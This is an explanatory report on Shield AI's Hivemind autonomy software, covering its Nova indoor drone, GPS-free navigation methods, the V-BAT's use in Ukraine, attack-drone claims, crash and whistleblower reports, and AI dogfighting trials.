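# Shield AI's Hivemind: how the autonomy software works, what the company claims for it, and how it grew from an indoor drone to a developer kit

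## The "AI pilot" idea and the Nova indoor quadcopter

Hivemind is autonomy software for uncrewed aircraft. Shield AI, a defence company in San Diego, develops it and calls the part that flies a mission an "AI pilot". In The War Zone's *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI’s Brandon Tseng*, co-founder Brandon Tseng describes the idea as self-driving technology that lets an aircraft complete a mission "without GPS, without communications, without a remote pilot". The first aircraft to carry Hivemind was Nova, a quadcopter for searching inside buildings.

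Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, started the company in 2015 with his brother Ryan, who had sold an earlier start-up to Qualcomm, and Andrew Reiter. They first worked on a problem Tseng knew from his service, which was clearing buildings room by room without knowing who is inside. *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield* (Mathews, 2025) reports that the founders turned down an early $5 million investment because it required them to give up military work. In August 2016, according to the award notice in SAM Daily (2016), the company received $1 million for a nine-month project to build a prototype drone for Naval Special Warfare Command and the Pentagon office now called the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). Shield AI has since discontinued Nova. According to Ryan Tseng, the Pentagon's budget for quadcopters was relatively small, and in 2021 the company turned to a larger surveillance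 drone, the V-BAT.

### Autopilot and mission autonomy

Many aircraft already fly themselves in some sense. The levels of autonomy that Reiter described in an interview published by Shield AI (2019) help show what Hivemind adds. At the first level, simple stabilisation keeps the aircraft in the air. At the next, waypoint guidance takes it from point A to point B. At the level above that, software picks its own destinations to reach a larger goal, such as covering an area with sensors.

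An autopilot does the first two jobs. It works the motors to hold a given heading, speed and altitude, but it cannot determine whether the room on the left still needs to be searched. Mission autonomy is the software that determines this and sends the autopilot its next heading. Tseng told The War Zone that Hivemind "interacts with the autopilot" and with the aircraft's other systems much as a human pilot would.

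Companies now buy and sell the two layers separately. sUAS News' *Shield AI and UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía partner to expand Hivemind autonomy* (2026) announces an integration deal between Shield AI and a Spanish firm specialising in guidance, navigation and control. According to Shield AI (2026), the US Air Force also chose to evaluate mission autonomy as a separate product for its uncrewed combat jets.

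### What goes wrong without GPS

A satellite receiver gives an aircraft a position that may be a few metres off, but the error does not grow with time. Without satellite positioning, the aircraft has to rely on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The software adds up the acceleration readings to get velocity, then adds up the velocities to get distance, and small errors accumulate at both steps.

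Suppose an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high and nothing corrects it. This figure is chosen for convenience and not taken from any Shield AI aircraft. It is about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, and misjudging the aircraft's tilt by 0.06 of a degree would have the same effect. After time *t*, a constant bias *b* produces a velocity error of *bt* and a position error of ½*bt*². The position is therefore wrong by 18 m after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten. Indoors, an error of one metre is already a problem because it is roughly the width of a doorway, and the error reaches that size after about 14 seconds.

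A drone can correct its inertial estimate by continually comparing it with something fixed in the outside world, such as a wall or a door frame. But every sensor that could do this fails in some conditions. According to Reiter, GPS does not work indoors, cameras do not help in the dark, and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) fails where the surroundings lack distinctive structure. Cushman reports in *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward* that Ryan Tseng has compared the inside of a concrete building or a cave to a small electronic-warfare battlefield, because neither GPS nor communications are assured there. The comparison explains why a company with ambitions for jets began with a drone for searching rooms.

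Independent testers measured how hard the problem was in those years, though not on Shield AI's drones. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called Fast Lightweight Autonomy from 2015 to 2018. Three teams put their own sensors and software on a common airframe and flew it without GPS or a radio link. *Threading the Needle* (Norton and Yanco, 2025) reports that 71 of 120 runs in a mock warehouse reached the goal. In the last and most varied test of the first phase, which sent the drones from scrubland into a building and back out, 49 of 303 runs reached the goal and only 23 returned home. The programme aimed for speeds of 20 m/s on 20 watts of computing, and its drones had to reach a goal rather than search a building. We can therefore infer little about Nova in particular from these rates, but they show that a single successful flight was weak evidence of a reliable system.

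### Perception, cognition and action

Shield AI divides the work of its AI pilot into perception, cognition and action. Brandon Tseng credits this scheme to the company's chief technology officer, Nathan Michael, formerly of Carnegie Mellon University. Shield AI's *The Critical Role of Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2024), by the engineer Willy Logan, gives the fullest public description of perception.

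A sensor manager first converts the output of each camera, radar or inertial unit into a standard message, so that later modules do not need rewriting when a different camera is fitted. It also prioritizes demands on the sensors. State estimation then combines the readings into one estimate of the aircraft's position, velocity, acceleration and orientation.

Detection uses machine-learning models to pick out objects around the aircraft, in some cases classify them, and attach a measure of confidence. Each detection is only a snapshot, so the tracking module has to establish whether the figure in this frame is the same person as in the last one, or whether a radar return and a patch of an image come from the same vehicle. It then produces a single track for each object. Mapping puts all of this into georeferenced maps, along with non-physical boundaries such as blocks of controlled airspace.

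Cognition comes next. *Delivering Hivemind* (Burtness, 2023) describes planning components that use this model of the world to choose the next action, balancing the objective against safety. In a building search, that means choosing which unexplored space to visit and then finding a collision-free path to it. The action part turns the path into control commands and manages any payload. As the aircraft moves, its sensors return new data and the cycle repeats.

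All of this runs on a computer aboard the aircraft, an arrangement engineers call edge computing. Michael said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Hivemind Working Toward Resilient Intelligent Teams* that the software will use GPS, a radio link or an operator's input if available, but doesn't need any of them.

Logan points out that errors in perception pass down the chain into cognition and produce bad decisions. He adds that simple assisted autonomy can mask such flaws, which then grow worse as the autonomy becomes more advanced. This is plausible, because a remote pilot watching the video will notice if the map has a wall in the wrong place, but without a pilot nobody will catch the error.

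### Why a factor graph

Flying without GPS depends mostly on state estimation, and Shield AI made a definite technical choice about how to do it. The traditional tool is the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of where the aircraft is and how uncertain that estimate is. At each step it predicts the next state, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and takes a weighted average of the two, with more weight on whichever is more certain. Then it discards the measurement. This takes little computation, and if the system is linear and the noise well behaved, no other method does better on average. But camera and lidar measurements are not linear. The usual extension of the filter replaces the true curve with a straight line drawn at the current estimate, and if that estimate later turns out to have been poor, the filter cannot go back and redraw the line.

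A factor graph keeps the history by treating the aircraft's positions at many moments, and often the positions of landmarks, as unknowns. Each measurement becomes a "factor" that links some of these unknowns. Inertial measurements link one position to the next, and a camera measurement links a position to a landmark such as a door frame. The software searches for the whole set of positions that minimises the sum of ((predicted − measured) / σ)² over all the measurements, where σ is the expected error of each one, so more precise measurements count for more.

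The advantage is easiest to see when the aircraft returns to a place it has already visited. Suppose a drone flies around a square of four corridors and estimates that it is 1.2 m from where it started, but its cameras show that it is back at the starting doorway. A basic Kalman filter corrects the current position but leaves the earlier path, and any map built from it, distorted. A factor graph spreads the 1.2 m error over the whole loop, 0.3 m to each corridor if all four are equally uncertain. This correction, which engineers call loop closing, also moves the walls in the map into place.

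Logan writes that the optimiser, which Shield AI first developed for Nova 2, can work either in one large batch or incrementally as data arrive. He calls loop closing and the reprocessing of old data "challenging" for Kalman filters, which is fair, since engineers can build filters that keep past positions and landmarks, but the computation required rises rapidly. Factor graphs can also go wrong, because two identical hotel corridors can trigger a false match, and a single one can distort an entire map. Logan gives no figure for accuracy, such as metres of drift per hundred metres flown, so his article supports the choice of method but doesn't show how well Shield AI's version performs.

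When aircraft fly as a team, Hivemind combines their maps by synchronising what the company calls a Distributed Global Map, so that one drone need not search rooms another has already covered. Michael says the teams do not depend on any particular aircraft or on a central point of contact, which implies that each aircraft has to hold its own copy of the map. Synchronising the copies requires a radio link. When the link fails, the copies begin to differ, and in the worst case, Michael says, each aircraft carries on alone.

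### Nova 1 and Nova 2

*Autonomy for the World* (2025), a Shield AI case study by one of the engineers who built Nova 2, describes Nova 1 as having a single camera and a 2D lidar, which scans one flat slice of the surroundings. Reiter's 2019 account instead lists GPS, cameras and lidar "plus another dozen sensors", including acoustic ones to find the glass that lasers and cameras miss. The accounts could both be right if the later one includes only the main mapping sensors.

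Nova 1 mapped a building as a floor plan of cells, each marked free, occupied or unknown. It explored by flying to a frontier, a place where free space borders unknown space. Its sensors then filled in some of the unknown cells, new frontiers appeared further on, and the search ended when none remained. DIU's *Shield AI — Autonomous Tactical Airborne Drone*, the customer's account, describes the quadcopter as going to unexplored spaces nearest the building's entrance, avoiding static obstacles, and sending a map and video to a ground station with a delay of less than 300 milliseconds.

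A floor plan doesn't show spaces such as those under a table or above a half-height partition. For Nova 2, the engineers replaced the single camera and lidar with 15 cameras, several of which measure depth as well as colour, and built three-dimensional maps at a resolution of 5 cm. At that resolution, a flat plan of a floor 20 m square takes 160,000 cells, while a three-dimensional map of the same floor with a 3 m ceiling takes 9.6 million. Nova 2 therefore moved finished pieces of the map to file storage and sent the operator flat slices of it, compressed into floor plans.

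Frontier exploration did not scale to three dimensions either, according to the case study. Nova 2 instead sampled possible viewpoints, with a bias towards promising ones, and ranked them by expected information gain, which is how much the view from each spot should reduce the uncertainty in the map. A view through an open door into an unmapped room scores high because it would reveal thousands of unknown cells at once, while a view of a wall already on the map scores close to zero.

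The onboard computer, an Nvidia module, was ten times as capable as Nova 1's but had 30 to 40 times as much data to process. Early planning software managed one or two cycles every ten seconds, too slow for a mission. After months of moving work to the graphics processor, the team reached these rates:

| Task on Nova 2 | Cycles per second |
|---|---|
| Full state estimation | 10 |
| Local planning (the path just ahead) | 20 |
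| Global planning (where to explore next) | 2 |

Burtness made a looser claim in 2023, writing that the full cycle of perceiving, planning and adapting happens "hundreds of times per second". On Nova 2, the software chose where to go next twice a second, which is probably quite enough for searching a building. Low-level motor control often does run hundreds of times per second, and other aircraft may differ from Nova 2.

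The case study is also fairly candid about what went wrong. In early prototypes, state estimation often failed in places without much visual detail, where the software had too few distinct points to follow from frame to frame. Electric currents on board could throw the compass off by more than 20 degrees, and a disk fault froze every critical process for one second in every 80 to 100. The engineers fixed these problems. In extreme desert heat the processor slowed down, so they had the software track fewer visual features, which made the state estimate worse but kept the system running. Reflections from glass and "limited observability in long tunnels" remained, and the team adapted the planning software to cope with them. Every stretch of wall in a long tunnel looks the same, so the sensors can place the drone between the walls but give little indication of how far along it has flown.

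The case study has no tally of the kind DARPA's testers kept, which would show how many buildings the drones tried to search and how many they searched without a crash or a lost drone. It mentions simulation and nearly daily flight tests but gives no results from them.

### The claim of combat use

Shield AI says that Nova quadcopters have flown on "high-stakes, high-impact missions since 2018", most recently in Israel for indoor reconnaissance and hostage rescue. Tseng (2023) said in a written statement to US senators, *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security*, that quadcopters with the AI pilot were saving the lives of American and allied troops in combat.

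Parts of the story have good sources outside the company, though none of these sources is evidence that Nova was used in combat. The award notice confirms the 2016 contract, and DIU's page describes what the quadcopter could do. Associated Press (2017) described a demonstration in Tampa in which Nova flew through a mock building in a few minutes, avoiding objects, detecting human forms and mapping the interior, a job that might take a human team half an hour.

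The 2018 date has less evidence behind it. Cushman, citing a LinkedIn post by Shield AI, writes that Nova has been in combat with US and allied special operations forces since that year. Privacy International's *Dual-use tech* also gives 2018 as the year of first deployment, but the passage closely follows the company's own description of the aircraft. Secrecy may well explain the lack of detail, since special operations units seldom publish what equipment they used and where.

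The evidence for Israeli use is somewhat stronger. Mathews reports as fact that Israeli forces used Nova in October 2023 to explore Hamas's tunnels under Gaza, and Michael also described tunnel missions to Inside Unmanned Systems. Privacy International cites the Israeli hostage-rescue work, as well as surveillance by police in San Diego. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Israeli forces flew Nova in Gaza. That doesn't establish how well it worked there, and the engineers knew that position estimates were weak in some places, including long tunnels.

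### What the company says about the human role

Logan describes an operator who stays "on-the-loop", meaning the operator supervises and can step in, but the aircraft does not need approval for each move. Burtness writes that humans supply the intent and that the platforms "always allow humans to re-task the systems".

Michael's account of the tunnels shows the limit of this. He says the drone loses its radio link "pretty quickly" underground. It then picks its own route, monitors its own condition and, when the battery runs low, does whatever the operator specified before the flight, probably returning to where it started. The operator can't re-task the drone while it is out of contact, so human control during that time consists of the instructions given before launch. Most people would accept this for a drone that only maps and films.

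The War Zone asked Tseng whether someone monitors the aircraft and humans are in the loop when weapons are involved. "Absolutely, 100% we have a ground control station," he replied. He then described an engineer who was in charge of several V-BATs while briefing about 20 government customers, who were surprised to learn that he was also the one flying. Tseng said one person might command a hundred aircraft, or a thousand, or maybe ten thousand. A ground station would let someone authorise force, but having one doesn't mean that someone must, and Tseng's story is about how little attention each aircraft needed.

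Tseng was more direct in *Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon* (MacColl, 2024), where he said that the use of lethal force "is a human decision and it will always be a human decision". MacColl notes that the US military does not currently buy fully autonomous weapons but does not forbid companies from developing them. In a 2026 interview, Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, Tseng said that human control over that decision is company policy, and that the system then helps carry out the commander's intent.

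There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but these statements describe policy, not a mechanism. The Pentagon directive that Tseng cited to the senators requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for approval well before a strike. In the same statement he called the weaponisation of autonomous systems inevitable. Hivemind is already moving in that direction. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program* reports a contract to make it the AI pilot of a one-way attack drone. If a person approves a target before launch and the link then drops, the onboard software has to determine without human help whether the object in front of it is still that target.

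## Flying under jamming: the V-BAT drone and guided munitions

The V-BAT is a surveillance drone 3.8 m long that takes off and lands on its tail. A fan inside a ring-shaped duct lifts it straight up, then it tilts over and flies like an ordinary aeroplane, so it needs no runway and can work from a ship's deck. Shield AI acquired the V-BAT by buying its maker, Martin UAV, in 2021, so its engineers had to add Hivemind to an aircraft that already flew. Mathews puts the V-BAT's endurance at 13 hours, its ceiling at 18,000 feet and its price at about $1 million.

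### From rooms to open country and sea

Nova could correct its position against walls a few metres away, but a V-BAT at 3,000 m has only the ground far below. Shield AI's *V-BAT Teams*, the product page for the team version of the drone, lists visual odometry among the onboard computer's main jobs. This method tracks distinct points on the ground from one camera frame to the next. If a point directly below shifts by a small angle θ (in radians), an aircraft at height *h* has moved by roughly *hθ*, so any error in height causes an equal percentage error in distance. A hypothetical 2% error would put the aircraft's estimated position 2 km out after 100 km.

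Without a view of the ground, navigation is much less accurate. An airspeed sensor measures a drone's motion relative to the air, so it can't detect wind by itself. An undetected wind of 5 m/s carries a drone 18 km off course in an hour.

The loop closing that helped Nova is also less useful here, because a drone flying 100 km into hostile territory doesn't see its starting point again until it comes home. Instead, the drone can match its camera image to a stored map, which gives a fresh position each time and stops the error from growing. *American Drone Startup Notches Rare Victory in Ukraine* (Somerville, 2024) mentions "internal maps" in Shield AI's drones, so the V-BAT probably does some of this. Map matching doesn't work over open sea, because waves move and look alike. But the first mission that Brandon Tseng proposed for teams of V-BATs was maritime surveillance, and the product page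 does not explain how they would hold an accurate position over water for hours.

Jamming also affects the radio link. Nova could finish its search and bring the map back, but a surveillance drone that finds a missile launcher has to report it before the launcher drives away. Hivemind can keep the aircraft on its mission when the link fails, but it can't get the report through.

### Which software does what

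Nathan Michael told Mathews that the first V-BATs Shield AI sent to Ukraine did not have Hivemind on board, so the V-BAT can take off, hover, tip into level flight and follow a route on its ordinary autopilot. Hivemind adds navigation without GPS, route planning in response to what the sensors find, and coordination with other aircraft.

Rosenberg (2025), in *Navy League 2025*, describes an upgraded V-BAT, Block 5.3, that can take off and land without an operator, but does not say which software handles this. Heath Niemi, a Shield AI vice-president, told Rosenberg in April 2025 that Hivemind integration was still "ongoing". We therefore can't assume that every V-BAT reported to have succeeded or crashed was flying on Hivemind.

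### V-BAT Teams

Shield AI launched V-BAT Teams in October 2023. The product is a computer with an Nvidia graphics processor that runs Hivemind and fits into one of the V-BAT's three payload bays. One operator gives the team a goal from a briefcase-sized ground station, and the aircraft react to each other and to what they find. In the company's example, one V-BAT marks a target with a laser and a second releases a small guided bomb.

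The product page advertises round-the-clock coverage of 30,000 square miles, or about 78,000 km². Four aircraft would each have to cover about 19,400 km². At its top speed of 90 km/h, with a camera that searches a strip 5 km wide (an assumed figure), a V-BAT would cover 450 km² an hour and take 43 hours to search its share once, more than three times its endurance. Tseng conceded to The War Zone that four aircraft would probably not cover such an area immediately. He said the software had flown 16 or 30 aircraft in simulation and that the real constraint was the work of operating so many.

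In the launch announcement, Shield AI (2023) promised deliveries in 2024, starting with teams of four aircraft, and said team size would "double annually for the foreseeable future". At that pace, teams would have reached 32 aircraft by late 2026. Tseng later told The War Zone that an unnamed customer would receive four aircraft in the last quarter of 2024.

Shephard Media's *Shield AI successfully demonstrates autonomous teaming with V-BAT UAS* describes a later demonstration for the US Air Force's innovation arm, in which three V-BATs monitored simulated wildfires. In April 2025, after the promised delivery date, Niemi described teaming as "coming down the road". Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes a flight test in which Hivemind coordinated a V-BAT with another type of aircraft. None of these accounts mentions a customer using a team of four.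 Shield AI may have delivered the product without announcing it, since Tseng would not name the buyer, but Niemi's remark suggests that it was late.

### The jamming tests in Ukraine

Near the Ukrainian front, GPS is "often effectively unavailable", according to IISS (2026), a London research institute for military affairs. Somerville reports that Ukraine was losing at least 10,000 drones a month to electronic warfare in 2024. V-BATs without Hivemind could not cope with electronic warfare either, and Shield AI needed about eight months to add the software. The aircraft went back for testing in June 2024, so the company must have done much of that work after announcing that V-BATs with Hivemind "can be purchased today".

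Seven jammers ran at full power for two days on a range west of Kyiv without bringing down the V-BAT. Somerville's sources were the Ukrainian testers and a Ukrainian military document. Defense One's *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW* (2024) cites a Ukrainian military report from June, and Mathews also saw Ukrainian documents. All three outlets may have seen the same document, but because it came from the Ukrainian military rather than Shield AI, this is the best outside evidence for the V-BAT's resistance to jamming.

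American and NATO sceptics still wanted a test against the enemy, Tseng told Defense One. In August, a V-BAT took off near Dnipro, about 40 km behind the front, and flew about 100 km beyond it. There it found Russian Buk anti-aircraft missiles, which Ukrainian rocket artillery then destroyed. Most of the detail comes from Tseng, who was present, but Mathews writes that Ukrainian documents recorded this test, too, as a success.

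The mission is better evidence about the drone's navigation than the range test, where the aircraft only had to keep flying. The drone locates a target by adding the target's direction and distance to its own estimated position. If the camera's direction is wrong by one degree, the calculated position of a target 5 km away is off by 87 m, on top of any error in the drone's own position. The rockets hit, so the combined error was probably modest. But Tseng said the rockets burst in the air, which spreads fragments widely and allows for some inaccuracy. An operator could also have corrected the coordinates by comparing the video with a map.

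The flight tested operation without communications for part of the time at most. Somerville describes airspace in which "GPS and most radios wouldn't work", but the drone alerted the Ukrainians to the missiles, so some link must have worked.

### What the aircraft did afterwards

Ukraine asked for more than 200 V-BATs, according to Somerville. By December 2025, Shield AI had sent just over 16, most of them paid for by European allies. The company told Mathews that the drones had flown more than 35 missions that year and identified more than 200 Russian targets. In April, for example, a V-BAT spent two days finding two headquarters and barracks used by Russian drone pilots, about 80 km inside Russian-held territory.

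These numbers work out to about six targets per mission, which is plausible for a drone that can watch an area for hours, but only about two missions per aircraft in the year. Some aircraft may have arrived late, and one "mission" can evidently last more than a day, but this is still light use for a front-line drone. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian forces master American V-BAT drone system* relays a Ukrainian report that the country's forces received the aircraft and used them successfully. The report supports the claim that the aircraft were used, but doesn't confirm the company's totals.

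It is also unclear how much the V-BATs did on their own. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. It used the US military's definition, under which a system reaches its goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A V-BAT that can navigate through jamming would not meet that definition if people choose where it searches and identify what it sees.

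### Hivemind in attack drones

Shield AI has since moved from finding targets to hitting them. *DSEI 2025* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the company began testing a V-BAT that passes target data to a Ukrainian loitering munition, a drone that can wait in the air before diving into its target. By May 2026, Brandon Tseng was saying that Shield AI had shipped "hundreds of AI pilots" to Ukraine for one-way attack drones (Newdick, 2026, *U.S. Military's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*).

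Software can navigate such a drone to the target area without GPS and steer its final dive after the radio link drops. Links often fail during the dive because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and because jammers tend to be placed near what they protect. If the software has already picked out the target in the camera image, it can keep the drone pointed at the target.

In June 2026, Shield AI announced a test in Segovia, Spain, with the European manufacturer Destinus, in which a drone followed the terrain, accepted new target information in flight and made its final manoeuvre "on operator command" (Shield AI, 2026). However, Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* describes the software piloting attack drones in Ukraine "without GPS and communications", conditions in which a drone could not receive such a command.

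The same month, Ryan Tseng told Aviation Week that munitions assisted by Hivemind hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts (*Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*). In May, his brother had told Newdick that one attack drone in ten used to hit its target, but "now they're 10 out of 10".

Neither figure comes with a number of shots, so it is unclear how precise either one is. Three hits in four attempts is 75%, but at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with a true rate from 19% to 99%. With 75 hits in 100, the range narrows to 65% to 83%. Even ten hits in ten would be compatible with a true rate of 69%, so the brothers' figures don't necessarily conflict.

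The hit rate also comes without the conditions under which it was measured. A parked lorry is easier to hit than a moving one, and the rate is higher if it excludes drones that were shot down or got lost on the way. Brandon Tseng did give a baseline, "one out of every 10", but did not say whether it came from the same drones, crews and kinds of target. If Ukrainian units saved the expensive drones for clear, stationary targets, part of the improvement would come from that choice and not from Hivemind.

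The software could be worth buying even if the true hit rate is far below 75%. Brandon Tseng says the AI pilot accounts for about $1,000 of the price of an $8,000 drone. Assuming the same drone would cost $7,000 without it, the software lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by more than a seventh, for example from 10% to 11.5%. At 75%, each hit would cost about $10,700 in drones, compared with $70,000 at 10% without the software. The Ukrainians' reasons for using it are therefore weak evidence for the 75% figure.

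### Crashes, injuries and complaints

In April 2025, Shield AI (2025) wrote that the V-BAT "has earned its reputation for reliability". But in a June 2026 Reuters investigation, *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13 billion Silicon Valley military startup*, Jeans reported that crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's own fleet within 18 months. The count comes from two people with knowledge of the matter. In February 2026, Shield AI paused flights for several weeks after a run of crashes, one of which started a grass fire that burned more than 40 acres in Texas.

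Shield AI did not comment on the crashes in its own fleet. It replied that customers had experienced only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025, that such mishaps are common for this kind of drone, and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. The figures of 10 and 50 are compatible because they describe different fleets, and test crews take risks that customers avoid. If the 18,000 hours include the company's own flights, they give a rough upper limit on its average flying time between losses. If all of those hours fell within the 18 months, 50 losses would mean one aircraft destroyed every 360 hours, or about every 30 flights of 12 hours. The hours actually span some seven years, so the average for those 18 months must have been lower.

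Jeans does not trace any of the crashes to Hivemind, the autopilot, the engine or the crew's handling. Guessing at a cause is especially risky because the Block 5.3 upgrade introduced a new engine, larger fuel tanks, new landing gear and automatic take-off and landing at about the same time.

In July 2025, according to Jeans, two employees flew a Cessna near a V-BAT to test whether it could detect and avoid other aircraft. The drone failed to detect the Cessna, and the employees had to steer out of the drone's way. One employee's young son was aboard. In a lawsuit reported by Claims Journal (2026), Jacob Miller, a former product manager, alleges that the manoeuvre injured the child and that Shield AI refused to report the incident. Neither account identifies the software the detection system used.

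The two hand injuries have more to do with handling. In 2024, a V-BAT tipped over during a US Navy test, and a serviceman who rushed to catch it lost the tips of three fingers in the propeller. Mathews obtained a summary of the Navy's investigation, which found that the preflight briefing did not give enough emergency instructions and that training for tip-overs included no practical exercises. Shield AI added warnings and hands-on training, and later introduced launch and landing without human help. But on 12 May 2026, a propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian naval official during training on a boat off Texas. Shield AI blamed "a violation of established safety procedures", while Romania's defence ministry said it was too early to assign fault.

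Miller also filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that Shield AI told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously when someone was piloting it by hand, and that staff falsified or removed data in mishap reports to help win contracts. He says the company fired him for raising safety concerns. Jeans found that at least three employees who had raised such concerns in the previous 18 months were dismissed or left. Shield AI says Miller's claims "lack merit" and that it will fight them.

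A former employee in a dispute with the company made these allegations, and Greece did not respond to Reuters about them. Greece ordered more V-BATs in November 2026, which suggests that it was still satisfied with the aircraft but doesn't show what happened in the test. If the complaint is right about the mishap reports, the company's count of 10 customer mishaps would need checking against the customers' own records.

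## From a test F-16 to uncrewed combat jets

Nova and the V-BAT had to navigate without GPS. In a dogfight, a close-range fight between fighter aircraft, the harder task is outmanoeuvring an opponent who reacts within a second or two. Shield AI gained much of its expertise in this by buying Heron Systems in July 2021. The year before, the small company's software had beaten an F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. Shield AI (2021) pointed to comparable results in China when it announced the purchase. Heron's general manager, Brett Darcey, said Shield AI stood out because its AI pilot was already in operational use.

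### How Heron trained its agent

Heron won the AlphaDogfight Trials, an eight-team contest that DARPA ran in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether software could learn to dogfight. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* the simulator that their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built for the contest around an open-source model of the F-16.

Heron used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent moves the stick and throttle, and the simulator calculates what happens next and returns a reward or a penalty. Over many attempts, the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high total reward, so nobody has to program the manoeuvres.

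*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by Pope, Ide and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, explains how the contest scored hits. An aircraft did damage, without firing bullets, for as long as its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. The damage per second at *d* feet was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, so a second at 1,000 feet did four times as much damage as a second at 2,500. At 1,000 feet the cone was about 35 feet across, roughly the wingspan of an F-16.

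An untrained agent almost never maneuvers an opponent into such a small space, so it gets hardly any reward to learn from. Lockheed's engineers got around this by adding rewards for intermediate steps. The Johns Hopkins team, which trained practice opponents for the contestants, started its agents on easier tasks and had them fight earlier versions of themselves. Heron trained its agent, Falco, for about five weeks against a league of 102 others that had different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the plane. The variety was meant to keep Falco from just learning one opponent's habits, as agents tend to do when they train against only one.

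Aviation Week's *DARPA* describes the training as "billions of dogfights" and as the equivalent of 30 years' experience. They can't both be literally true, because 30 years of non-stop flying is about 950 million seconds, so a billion dogfights would have to last less than a second each. Heron's own figure was at least 4 billion "training examples", which probably means single decisions. Falco made about ten decisions per second.

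In the finals, Falco beat Aurora Flight Sciences' agent by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed's by 16 to 4. It then won all five fights against "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. Darcey told Janes that Heron won because it used reinforcement learning for everything from handling the aircraft to tactics. But Lockheed's runner-up also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, according to Pope and colleagues. Two quite different designs each won every fight against an expert pilot, which suggests that the contest's conditions favoured software.

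### What the simulator gave the agent

The biggest advantage was that the simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft at every moment. In a real jet, the pilot or software has to work out where the opponent is from radar returns, infrared images or eyesight, and that information can be late, wrong or missing. In Shield AI's scheme of perception, cognition and action, the simulator handled perception, which had caused the most trouble on Nova.

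Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the forces of a hard turn, which may have helped him as much as it hurt him, since a real pilot would have to endure them. The Air Force's training rules, which require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid gunshots from nearly head-on, mattered more. Both aircraft routinely broke these limits in the simulator, but Banger had spent a career obeying them and said that the AI exploited the habit. Falco won with aggressive gun attacks as the aircraft met. In the fifth fight, Banger manoeuvred to avoid these early attacks and survived longer, but still lost.

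### The X-62A flights

DARPA's follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), put the agents into a real jet, the X-62A. The Air Force has modified this two-seat F-16 so that software can fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that Shield AI, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory all flew agents on it in December 2022. The agents used simulated weapons against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board ready to take over. As DARPA had expected, the jet behaved somewhat differently from the simulator.

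In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished by flying nose to nose. An officer from the Air Force Test Pilot School, quoted by The Debrief, said the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their combined speed, which would have put them a little over a second from collision.

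The two pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take control away from the AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. This is good evidence that the agents could fly a fighter without doing anything alarming, which was the main purpose of the tests. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. They also had to add a rule against overloading the airframe before the agents flew a real jet, because the early simulations had none.

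DARPA did not disclose who won. Its programme manager, Ryan Hefron, cited national security and said that the question missed the point of the tests (Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024)). James Valpiani, who headed the Test Pilot School, said that a trusted agent is one that achieves its objectives while following the safety norms that human pilots learn. An agent flying by those norms could not have used the close, head-on gun attacks with which Heron's agent beat Banger, so a win on the X-62A would have required different tactics.

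In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the test F-16 during a mock dogfight. DefenseScoop (2024) describes Shield AI's agent on the flight as a "direct descendant" of Heron's agent. Other companies' agents also flew the jet with Kendall aboard, according to The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024).

These agents still did not have to find their opponent. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, writes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the X-62A's agent received the data it needed from the other aircraft, not from sensors. That data might be fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors produce megabits per second. An enemy would not transmit its position and would probably jam the radar. The X-62A flights therefore show that the agents could handle a real aircraft, but not that they could fight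 with the information a pilot has in combat. DARPA and the Air Force have since begun to work on this. In 2026 they flew standard F-16s with automated flight controls and sensors under a programme called VENOM (DARPA).

### The 99.9% claim

Brandon Tseng told The War Zone, "We win 99.9% of engagements with our fighter jet AI pilot." He called this "superhuman" and said it was the worst the AI pilot would ever be. He did not say who the opponents were or whether the engagements were real.

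Heron's results in 2020 were well short of that. Across the semifinal, the final and the fights with Banger, Falco scored 38 kills and suffered 6, which gave it 86% of the kills. This doesn't disprove the claim, because the software has had years to improve and the other finalists were stronger opponents than most.

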